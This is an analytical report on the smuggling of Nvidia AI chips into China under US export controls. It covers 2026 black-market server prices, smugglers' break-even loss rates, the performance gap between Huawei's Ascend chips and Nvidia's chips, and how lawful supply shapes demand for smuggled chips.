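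In 2025 premiums were modest for older chips and higher for newer ones. ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* puts a server with eight H200s at around $250,000 in China, slightly above the world price, and one with eight chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation at over $600,000. In July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times found servers with eight B200s, a Blackwell chip, selling for 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000). That was about 50% above US prices and gave the seller a margin of more than $100,000 per server. One distributor told the Financial Times that the trade was "like a seafood market" with "no shortage".

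#### The B300 in 2026

The B300, the chip that followed the B200, became the one buyers wanted most, and its price took off in 2026. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Financial Times reporting, has a B300 server starting at 4 million yuan around the end of 2025 and more than doubling in six months. Other reports fill in the rest of the year:

- April: Caijing's sources quoted 5.5 to 7 million yuan in Shenzhen, or roughly $0.8 to $1 million.
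- Late June: the price passed 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, according to 快科技's *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site.
- September: Caijing's sources quoted more than 15 million yuan.
- 10 October: the quotes had passed 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million.
- 9 November: Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave $2.8 million.
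- Late November and early December: quotes were around $3 million, or 20 million yuan. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, put the top of the range at $3.4 million, five to six times the US price.

Prices of older chips then rose too. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000 by June 2026. If those servers held eight chips, each chip cost about $10,000, roughly what an A100 had cost outside China three years earlier.

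#### Quotes and sales

Nearly all of the 2026 figures are asking prices, often for goods that nobody had verified. One middleman whom Caijing followed searched for B300 servers for two months without completing a sale. When he went to a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of B300s was said to be staying, he found forty or fifty people in the lobby and on the street, all of them middlemen. Several middlemen may advertise the same server, each adding a margin, and some advertise servers that do not exist. But another middleman told Caijing that he had counted at least four B300 servers in warehouses in Hong Kong.

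A quote may also leave out part of the deal. One owner would sell a server on the spot only to a buyer who also agreed to buy eight more for later delivery.

Prices for later delivery were much lower than spot prices. In early August 2026 a procurement firm offered B300 servers in Shenzhen for $1.35 million, with delivery in 8 to 12 weeks. A contract dated 8 September priced one at 10.3 million yuan including tax (about $1.5 million), with delivery in 4 to 8 weeks, when spot quotes were above 15 million yuan. The discount of about a third was partly compensation for the risk that the server would never arrive, since sellers sometimes break these contracts and sell to somebody else when prices rise quickly. Still, the contract price is probably a better guide than the spot price to what a well-connected seller needed to bring in another server, because the seller was willing to promise one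 at that price.

Reports also differ on the price abroad. Caijing uses $550,000 for a B300 server in the United States, while 快科技 uses about $400,000. At the late June price of $1.1 million in China, the premium is 100% using Caijing's figure and 175% using 快科技's. Ferreira's multiple implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000 in November, so $550,000 is the more reasonable choice for late 2026.

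### How many losses a smuggler can absorb

Prices matter to the seller mainly through the losses they let him survive. Leaving aside handling costs and penalties, he breaks even when:

loss rate = 1 − (price abroad ÷ price in China)

For the H100 in 2023, the break-even loss rate was 1 − (35,000 ÷ 42,000), or about 17%, so a smuggler who lost more than one chip in six lost money. For a B300 server at $3 million, it is 1 − (550,000 ÷ 3,000,000), or about 82%, so a smuggler could lose four out of five servers and still make a profit overall.

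| Date | Goods | Price in China | Price abroad | Premium | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | $42,000 | $35,000 | 20% | 17% |
| 2023 | A100 | $19,150 | $10,000 | 91% | 48% |
| July 2025 | B200 server | $420,000–490,000 | $280,000–330,000 | 50% | 33% |
| April 2026 | B300 server | $0.8–1.0 million | $550,000 | 50–90% | 32–47% |
| Late June 2026 | B300 server | $1.1 million | $550,000 | 100% | 50% |
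| September 2026 | B300 server | $2.2 million | $550,000 | 310% | 75% |
| 10 October 2026 | B300 server | $2.5 million | $550,000 | 360% | 78% |
| Early December 2026 | B300 server | $3.0 million | $550,000 | 450% | 82% |

In 2023, handling costs had a large effect on the loss rate at which smugglers would break even, but they now have almost none. A shell-company operation that spent $4,700 on handling each H100 would have broken even at a loss rate of about 5%. The cloud companies, at $580 a chip, would have broken even at about 15%. At either handling cost per chip, smuggling a B300 server is still profitable at a loss rate of 80%.

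The conclusion also holds even if the quoted prices are much too high. If buyers pay half of the advertised $3 million, the break-even loss rate is still 63%. At the contract price from September, it is 64%.

Grunewald and Aird assumed that about 2% of smuggled chips are lost to discovery, damage or diversion to other black markets, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 12%. They based this on little more than a rule of thumb that about one in ten shipping containers is inspected. Enforcement has become tougher since, and nobody has published a loss rate for 2026. Epoch AI's detection rate can't be used instead, because it includes deliveries discovered only after the smuggler had been paid, when discovery increases the expected penalty but doesn't recover the chips.

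Deterrence therefore depends mostly on penalties, which have to be far larger than they were. At a loss rate of 2%, a cloud company smuggling eight H100s in 2023 would have made about $45,000, so an average penalty above that would have made the trade unprofitable. The same calculation for a B300 server at $3 million gives about $2.4 million. If one seller in ten is caught, the fine would have to be about $24 million for every server he moved, or a prison sentence would have to deter him as much as that fine.

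The break-even rate is an average, which a small trader can't rely on. At a loss rate of 50%, a trader who can afford only one server has a one in two chance of losing everything, while a seller with a hundred servers will lose close to fifty and can count on the profit from the rest. High losses may therefore drive out small traders first and leave the trade to a few large ones.

A buyer who pays $3 million for a $550,000 server gets 82% less computing power per dollar than a US customer, counting only the price of the hardware. If smugglers charged only enough to break even, as in Grunewald and Aird's calculation, the buyer would get 3% to 20% less. Even when the controls fail to keep a chip out, they can make it several times as expensive. Handling costs of $5,000 to $38,000 account for at most 2% of the $2.45 million markup.

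### Why a higher price does not reveal the quantity

A record price for a B300 server in Shenzhen is consistent both with effective export controls and with a booming smuggling trade, so the price alone is not a good gauge of smuggling.

The price of smuggled chips in China can rise because buyers want more of them or because smuggling becomes harder. When demand grows, buyers bid up the price, smuggling becomes more profitable, and more chips arrive. When smuggling becomes harder, sellers lose more shipments or face larger penalties, so they need a higher price, and buyers purchase fewer chips at that price.

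How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a small price rise of 1% cuts purchases by 0.5%. Suppose that tougher enforcement triples the price and nothing else changes:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in quantity | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −42% | +73% |
| 1.0 | −67% | None |
| 1.5 | −81% | −42% |

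The first row describes a crackdown that succeeds but leaves the remaining smugglers with a more lucrative market. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman made this argument about illegal drugs in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006). They showed that when buyers respond weakly to price, tougher enforcement increases total spending on the drug, and sellers can put more resources into avoiding capture.

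Suppose demand also doubles, so that buyers want twice as many chips at any given price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tripled price then goes with a 15% increase in the number of chips instead of a 42% fall. The price alone therefore can't show whether the number of chips has risen or fallen. Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for smuggled chips, so the table can only illustrate the range.

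Chips also last for years, unlike drugs. If people expect the price to keep rising, owners have a reason to hold on to their servers and speculators have a reason to buy servers they don't need. Caijing met former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners who had rushed into the B300 trade. Hoarding can push up the price even if the number of chips crossing the border stays the same.

The premium has been a poor guide to how many chips are smuggled. A100s sold at a premium of 91% in 2023, when smugglers were probably moving hundreds of chips a year. In the summer of 2025 the premium on B200s was about 50%, and dealers sold around 24,000 chips in roughly three months. In 2023 smugglers could get few chips, and the chips that could be sold legally were nearly as good. By 2025 smugglers had found ways to buy in bulk, which raised the quantity and held the premium down.

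Demand and supply both seem to have shifted in 2026. Semafor reported that the B300's price had doubled to nearly $1 million because a crackdown had dried up the black market while companies were rushing to secure the best chips. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that, by early December, resellers in Shenzhen said B300 servers had sold out and buyers were turning to H200s, H100s and even A100s. Both reports suggest that supply tightened. But customs figures compiled by Nanos and colleagues suggest that at least as many servers reached China in 2026 as in 2025. The average value of those servers is close to prices abroad, so the Shenzhen premium probably hasn't inflated the total. The annual total could still hide a fall in the autumn, when prices rose fastest.

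Conditions outside China do not explain the rise. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, but 方 reports that in the United States they fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November.

That divergence followed the US rule of 16 November against renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. The rule came too late to explain most of the year's increase, since a B300 server already cost $2.8 million a week earlier, but it may have widened the smuggler's margin. Chinese companies that could no longer rent abroad had to look for chips at home, which raises the price in China. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers also began offering thousands of B300s originally meant for data centres that serve Chinese customers. This may lower the price abroad. However, the rule's licence requirement for transit countries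 also makes it harder to buy chips for diversion, and we can't tell from the price in Shenzhen which effect is larger.

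## The quality gap between chips available in China and abroad

A Chinese company has little reason to pay a smuggler's price if it can lawfully buy a chip that is nearly as good. The quality of the chips it can lawfully buy depends on BIS, which limits what Nvidia may sell in China, and on Chinese chip designers, above all Huawei.

### How a fixed threshold widens the gap

BIS's numerical threshold stays the same until BIS amends the rule, while chips sold elsewhere keep improving. Grunewald and Aird used an estimate that price-performance doubles about every two years. At that rate, a chip that never got better or cheaper would offer a quarter of the best foreign chip's computing power per dollar after four years, and a sixteenth after eight.

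Recent prices suggest a doubling time of two to three years. Grunewald and Aird priced an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in October 2022, at $35,000. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), puts the B300, about three years newer, at roughly $40,000. It can do 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 54,000:

H100: 15,800 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 0.45 per dollar

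B300: 54,000 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 1.35 per dollar

Price-performance tripled in three years, or doubled about every 1.9 years. But this figure uses the B300's 4-bit performance, which overstates the improvement because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and many training runs use longer numbers. On 8-bit numbers, the B300's TPP is about 36,000, so price-performance only doubled over the three years. The trend is also very crude because it is based on only two chips.

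The threshold applies to each chip regardless of price, and performance per chip has risen faster than performance per dollar because Nvidia has made its chips larger and more expensive. Nvidia rates Rubin, the generation it scheduled for the second half of 2026, at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 140,000, about nine times the H100's. That is 29 times the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in 2022, which the A100 exceeded by 4%.

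A chip held at the threshold could still become better value if its maker cut its price each year. The performance-density test that BIS added in 2023 prevents much of this, because a small, cheap chip can fail it by packing its computing power too tightly. Nvidia therefore has to spread the permitted computing power over a large piece of silicon, which can cost nearly as much to make as a full-strength chip.

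### Nvidia's chips on either side of the limit

Grunewald and Aird expected Nvidia to keep selling China chips with full computing power but slower links between chips, like the A800 and H800. BIS ruled this out within weeks. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had full-speed links but much less computing power.

The table compares the chips on three measures. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read the data stored beside it, and link speed is how fast it can send data to the chips connected to it.

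| Nvidia chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed each way (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 0.2 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 8.8 | 22.0 | 1.8 |

Preface's *Executive Briefing* lists the H20's rated maximum as 296 trillion operations a second. If those operations use 8-bit numbers, the chip's total processing performance (trillions of operations a second multiplied by bit length) is about 2,400. This is consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which puts the H200's rated maximum at over six times the H20's.

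Dividing the best chip abroad by the best one that Nvidia could lawfully sell in China gives the size of the gap:

| Period | Best lawful Nvidia chip in China | Best Nvidia chip abroad | Ratio of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | H800 | H100 | 1 |
| Most of 2024 | H20 | H200 | 6.7 |
| Late 2025 | H20 | B300 | 23 |
| Early 2026 | H200, with a licence | B300 | 3.4 |
| Once Rubin ships | H200, with a licence | Rubin | 8.8 |

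Grunewald and Aird correctly predicted that the gap would widen while the rule stayed the same, and it more than tripled between 2024 and late 2025. But BIS's decisions changed it more. The October 2023 rule created a gap in computing power where there had been none, and the January 2026 rule cut the gap by 85% for any company that could get an H200. Rubin would be 59 times better than the best lawful chip if that were still the H20.

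The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller. The H20 has more bandwidth than the H100, and the B300 has only twice as much as the H20.

### Huawei's chips in the same units

Huawei's AI chips were once close to the best available. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the best version of Huawei's first Ascend 910 could do 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 5,120. Nvidia's A100, the best chip of 2020, has a TPP of 4,992. But TSMC made that version of the Ascend in Taiwan, and US sanctions then cut Huawei off from TSMC.

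Its recent and planned chips compare as follows:

| Huawei chip | Date | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 16,000 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 (planned) | 32,000 | 2.0 | 14.4 |

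The TPP figures for the 960DT and 970 are based on the assumption that Huawei doubles computing power with each generation, as it promises in its roadmap. The memory figure for the 960DT comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian trade report.

Huawei's 2026 chips, the 950 series, have less computing power than its 2025 chip, the 910C, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* also notes. Epoch AI attributes this to the 950's much greater dependence on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whereas many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres, while those in the 950 are about 400. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a smaller piece is less likely to contain one, and Huawei probably gave up computing power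 to get more working chips.

According to TrendForce, a market research firm, Huawei claims that a card built on the 950PR has 2.8 times the H20's performance, at 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Adjusted for the length of the numbers, that is a TPP of 6,240, or 2.6 times the H20's, so the claim is about right. But the H20 is the weakest AI chip Nvidia has sold in years. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers and about 4.5 times as fast on 8-bit ones.

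Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach a factor of about 17.5 in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 970, expected in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to come near Nvidia's B200, which appeared in late 2024.

Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Moore Threads, MetaX and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, also design AI chips. They need the same scarce memory as Huawei, so one company's progress can partly hold back another's.

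### Transistors and memory

US and allied export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. It uses older machines that print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold lead until at least 2030, since SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser.

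Huawei must therefore get most of its planned fourfold improvement by 2028 from putting more silicon into each package. Nvidia is doing the same, and its silicon is denser. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the more immediate problem. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind. Huawei has had so little HBM that it built the 950PR around slower, cheaper memory, probably similar to the kind in phones, and saved its HBM for the 950DT.

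Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips grew by 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, faster than that of Western chips. But some of this growth depended on foreign parts, since a teardown of the 910C found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The 950PR, which probably doesn't use foreign parts, has half the 910C's bandwidth.

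### Software that favours Nvidia

Programmers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a set of tools that AI developers have used and debugged for well over a decade. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. The difference affects how much of a chip's rated speed a customer gets. Researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, put the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60% of an H100's, compared with 76% based on the chips' specifications. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

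Huawei is trying to make it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to its own. In *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA*, Zuhair describes a new version of Huawei's CANN software that lets programmers write code much as they would in Nvidia's CUDA, but says China's big cloud companies still lean towards Nvidia. In September 2026 Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive if a chip shortage forces Chinese laboratories to use it, because Huawei would learn from their complaints what to fix.

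Nvidia's CUDA software runs on both the H20 and H200 and on a smuggled B300. CUDA is therefore a reason to prefer a smuggled chip to Huawei's Ascend, but not to an Nvidia chip that can be bought legally.

### Training models

Training requires enormous amounts of arithmetic and constant communication between chips, the areas where Chinese chips are weakest. Using Epoch AI's data, Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

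Several companies have since reported much larger efforts. In June 2026 Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company said it trained the model on Chinese chips (Dotson 2026, *China's Meituan open-sources massive LongCat-2.0 AI model*). *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, and that ByteDance confirmed it had used Chinese chips for the main training stage of a series of open models.

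Chinese companies can train large models on Chinese chips, but it is hard to tell how common this is because many developers don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models, and Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The companies that do disclose their hardware are not a random sample, because a Chinese laboratory has good reason to announce that it used Huawei's chips but not that it used smuggled ones.

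Some announcements also claim less than they seem to. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend, according to techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. That claim is about how well the model runs on Ascend chips and leaves open which chips DeepSeek used to train it.

### Running models

A model answers a question in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read much of the model from memory again. The writing stage depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and there the gap nearly closes once price comes in. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300:

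| | Ascend 950DT | B300 | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | None |

The $20,000 price is a guess, since Huawei has not published one. But it helps explain why Huawei makes a separate version of the 950 for each stage and puts the slow memory in the version for reading prompts.

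Chinese developers have also begun designing models around the weaknesses of Chinese chips. In December 2026, MiniMax released M4, a model that keeps most of its working data on ordinary solid-state drives and only the most-used part in HBM. MiniMax reports that, at the same output speed, M4 on the 950DT handles three times as much traffic as Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, on Nvidia's GB300. The GB300 has twice the 950DT's memory and more than seven times its computing power.

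The comparison shows that a well-designed model can make up for a poor chip, but it is weak evidence about the chips themselves because MiniMax changed the model and the hardware at the same time. M4 might run even faster on a GB300, and MiniMax would then have as much reason as before to want one. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power.

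DeepSeek's figures are more direct evidence that Ascends can support a business. On 1 December, DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its models on Ascends. Chi and Xu report that each chip earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip that customers kept busy would earn back its purchase price in about seven weeks, before electricity and other costs.

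### Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

Huawei tries to make up for the gap by connecting more chips. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, joins up to 8,192. In theory, one SuperPoD has as much computing power as about 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks.

This approach makes the most sense for jobs too big for one rack. Each Nvidia chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to any other chip in its rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second to chips in other racks. Huawei connects far more chips through its fast network, which suits models divided into many "experts", only a few of which process any one token. Developers can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so that each weak chip does less work.

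Epoch AI doubts that this fully makes up the difference. Huawei cannot give 8,192 chips full-speed connections to one another, so messages between distant chips pass through several shared links that can become congested. The terabyte a second per chip that Huawei advertises is how fast a chip can send data into the network. Huawei has not published how fast the data arrives.

The extra chips also raise the cost and the number of failures. At Epoch AI's prices, the chips in a SuperPoD would cost about $164 million, and the equivalent B300s about $49 million. If an Ascend fails as often as a B300, the SuperPoD will have nearly seven times as many failures, and one failed chip can halt a training run. The additional switches and optical cables also use electricity and can fail. Nvidia says Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor, so a company that relies on older or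 weaker chips will need much more power for the same result.

LongCat-2.0 gives a rough idea of what a large Chinese cluster achieves. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that Meituan used 50,000 chips, cut its daily failure rate by more than 70%, and processed over a trillion tokens a day. The model uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

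6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations a day

2.9 × 10²³ ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 50,000 chips ≈ 67 trillion operations a second per chip

An H100 in a well-run cluster manages about 400 trillion operations per second, or 40% of its rated 16-bit speed. By this estimate, Meituan's 50,000 chips did the work of about 8,400 H100s. The true number could be higher, because the rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation for long texts and Meituan may not have used the whole cluster at once. Linking many chips still worked, though it took perhaps six to match one H100. Smugglers could have provided the same computing power by delivering 8,400 H100s, or about 1,050 servers.

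### The 2023 prediction

Grunewald and Aird predicted that Chinese-made chips would trail the best foreign ones in cost-effectiveness by one or more generations over the next decade. Three years later, the prediction holds for computing power. At $20,000, a 950DT provides 0.40 TPP per dollar, slightly less than the H100 did at $35,000. That puts the 950DT one generation behind the B300 and two behind Rubin.

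The lag is longer per chip. Huawei's 950DT falls between the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022, so it is at least four years behind. Epoch AI forecasts a lag of three to four years through 2030, which, if anything, understates the lag.

If the assumed price is right, the prediction looks wrong so far for memory bandwidth per dollar. Grunewald and Aird wrote when AI companies mostly wanted chips for training, and they did not separate the two measures. Rubin has nearly three times the B300's bandwidth and may well reopen the gap.

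### What a narrower gap would do to smuggling

The comparison with Huawei puts a ceiling on what a smuggled chip is worth to a buyer who can get as many Ascends as he wants. If a B300 gives 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar at the US price, he should pay up to 3.4 times that price and no more. For an eight-chip server at $550,000, assuming that the rest of the server adds the same proportion to both prices, the ceilings are:

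| What the buyer needs most | B300's advantage per dollar | Most he should pay for a B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit computing power | 3.4 times | $1.9 million |
| 8-bit computing power | About 2.25 times | $1.2 million |
| Memory bandwidth | None | $550,000 |

In June 2026, a B300 server cost $1.1 million in China and was still worth buying for its computing power. By December, sellers were asking $3 million, which made it worse value than Huawei's Ascend chips on every measure in the table. Either buyers could not get enough Ascends, or they expected them to perform far below their ratings. If poor software halved an Ascend's useful speed, the price ceilings would double, and a B300 server would be worth $3 million for 4-bit work.

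These ceilings also suggest that, as Chinese memory improves, companies that mostly run finished models would be the first to stop buying smuggled chips, because they gain little from a B300. Laboratories that train large models would keep buying for longer, particularly if their engineers have years of CUDA code.

If the 960DT arrives on time with double the computing power at the same price, the ceilings on a B300 server will fall by half. But smugglers will presumably be offering Rubin chips by then, and the 960DT is further behind Rubin than the 950DT is behind the B300. Chinese chips will reduce smuggling only if they improve faster than Nvidia's, and on present plans they will not. BIS could narrow the gap much sooner by licensing a better chip for export to China, but that would give China some of what the controls were meant to deny it.

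Progress at Huawei could also shift smuggling from AI chips to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in them. Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 of the 950DTs Huawei makes in 2026 will contain smuggled HBM. A customer who buys one of those instead of a smuggled B300 reduces the smuggling of AI chips but still relies on smuggled memory.

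## The supply of chips that can be bought lawfully in China

Huawei's Ascend chips limit what a buyer will pay for a smuggled chip only if the buyer can get them. Once lawful chips run out, a company must buy smuggled chips, rent chips abroad or go without, even if the lawful chips are nearly as good as the smuggled ones.

Suppose a lawful chip and a smuggled one are equally good, the lawful one costs $15,000, and either would earn a company $30,000 over its working life. While lawful chips are in stock, the company will pay at most $15,000 for a smuggled one. After the lawful chips sell out, it will pay up to $30,000, because without a chip it earns nothing.

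A small shortage can support a large smuggling trade. If Chinese companies want a million chips a year and lawful suppliers can deliver 900,000, the shortfall of 100,000 is four times Grunewald and Aird's threshold of 25,000 chips a year.

### The shortage of 2023

Grunewald and Aird guess that almost all smuggling in 2023 would have ended if Chinese buyers could have bought enough A800s and H800s. This fits the market that year, when Chinese technology companies had just ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's China chips and some buyers expected to wait more than half a year for delivery.

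Nvidia could not easily have made up the shortage. TSMC made the H800 and the H100 with the same process and was already working at full capacity, so more H800s for China would have meant fewer H100s for everyone else. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers had received about 237,000 A800s and H800s when BIS banned both chips in October 2023. Four Chinese companies alone had recently ordered between 200,000 and 500,000.

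The guess is plausible but explains only a few hundred smuggled chips. Hundreds of thousands of orders were outstanding, and hardly anyone filled them by smuggling, probably in part because H100s were scarce outside China too.

### The H20 restriction of 2025

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, the main AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. It reversed course in July. These three months are the best natural experiment on how lawful supply affects smuggling, because the supply changed suddenly and researchers can compare what happened before and after.

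According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the restriction, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. ChinaTalk puts the number of chips at about 1.5 million, which implies a price of about $12,000 each. *Despite Huawei's progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China*, a comment from the German research institute MERICS, puts sales in 2024 at a million H20s. Subtracting that from ChinaTalk's total leaves about half a million for the first three and a half months of 2025, nearly twice the previous year's pace. Some buyers may have been stocking up, which would have eased the shortage that followed.

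*Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025) summarises the Financial Times's findings that distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui sold B200s, H100s and H200s during the restriction, and that smuggled chips worth at least $1 billion entered China in three months. The next table compares these chips with the H20s that Nvidia sold in an average quarter of 2024. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that 55% of the smuggled chips were B200s, and assumes a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second for the B200s and about 4 for the rest.

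| | H20s sold in an average quarter of 2024 | Smuggled chips found by the Financial Times |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 250,000 | 24,000 |
| Value | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| H100-equivalents | 37,000 | 44,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |

In total, the smuggled chips had slightly more computing power than the missing H20s but only about 15% of the memory bandwidth. Companies valued the H20 mainly for running models, which depends on bandwidth, so the smuggled chips can't have replaced most of the capacity they lost. B200s are much better suited to training, which the H20 never did well.

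The arrival of the B200 in the same months could also explain much of the smuggling. Distributors began selling it in May, and Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* repeats the Financial Times's description of it as the most "sought-after" chip on the black market. Laboratories that trained large models would have wanted it even if the H20 had stayed on sale. Many of the Supermicro servers that allegedly reached China in April and May had also probably been ordered before the restriction began.

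Smuggling was also already rising. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips, or about 42,000 a quarter, which is more than the Financial Times found in the spring of 2025. The newspaper counted only sales it could document, while Epoch's estimate includes undetected ones, so the lower number doesn't show that smuggling fell. The newspaper's $1 billion figure alone doesn't show a surge either, but the size of the dealers is better evidence of one. The largest single deal that reporters had documented in 2024 was worth $230 million, while one dealer sold nearly $400 million worth of chips during the restriction.

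Epoch AI reports that demand for grey-market chips appeared to fall when the US government lifted the restriction on H20s. This is better evidence about cause, because the arrival of the B200 can't explain the fall. The B200 was no less attractive in July than in June. But the H20s had not yet arrived when demand fell. Nvidia had only announced that it would be allowed to resume sales, so some buyers may have been postponing purchases until they saw what they could buy lawfully.

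They did not get much, because the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered. Some buying did continue. C4ADS found restricted chips in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes from July 2025 to January 2026, but only a few dozen, which is too few to show a trend.

A similar episode followed in early 2026, when lawful H200s were stuck at the Chinese border. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes buyers looking for smuggled chips instead. A smuggled H200 is the same chip as a licensed one, so buyers who switch must be responding to availability. However, the report concerns buyers' intentions and doesn't give a number of chips.

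The H20 restriction therefore probably increased smuggling, but a good part of the $1 billion would have reached China anyway.

### Lawful imports since 2020

ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate what China has bought lawfully from foreign companies:

| Period | Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| 2020 to October 2022 | AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
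| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| From late 2023 | AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. The later Nvidia chips were made for China, so they are easier to count.

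The A800s and H800s that China imported in one year had the computing power of about 155,000 H100s, and the million H20s sold in 2024 had that of about 150,000. Lawful imports of computing power therefore hardly changed, while lawful imports of memory bandwidth grew at least fivefold. Smuggling still rose from hundreds of chips in 2023 to more than 100,000 in 2024, by the CNAS and Epoch AI median estimates, so a fall in lawful supply can't explain the rise.

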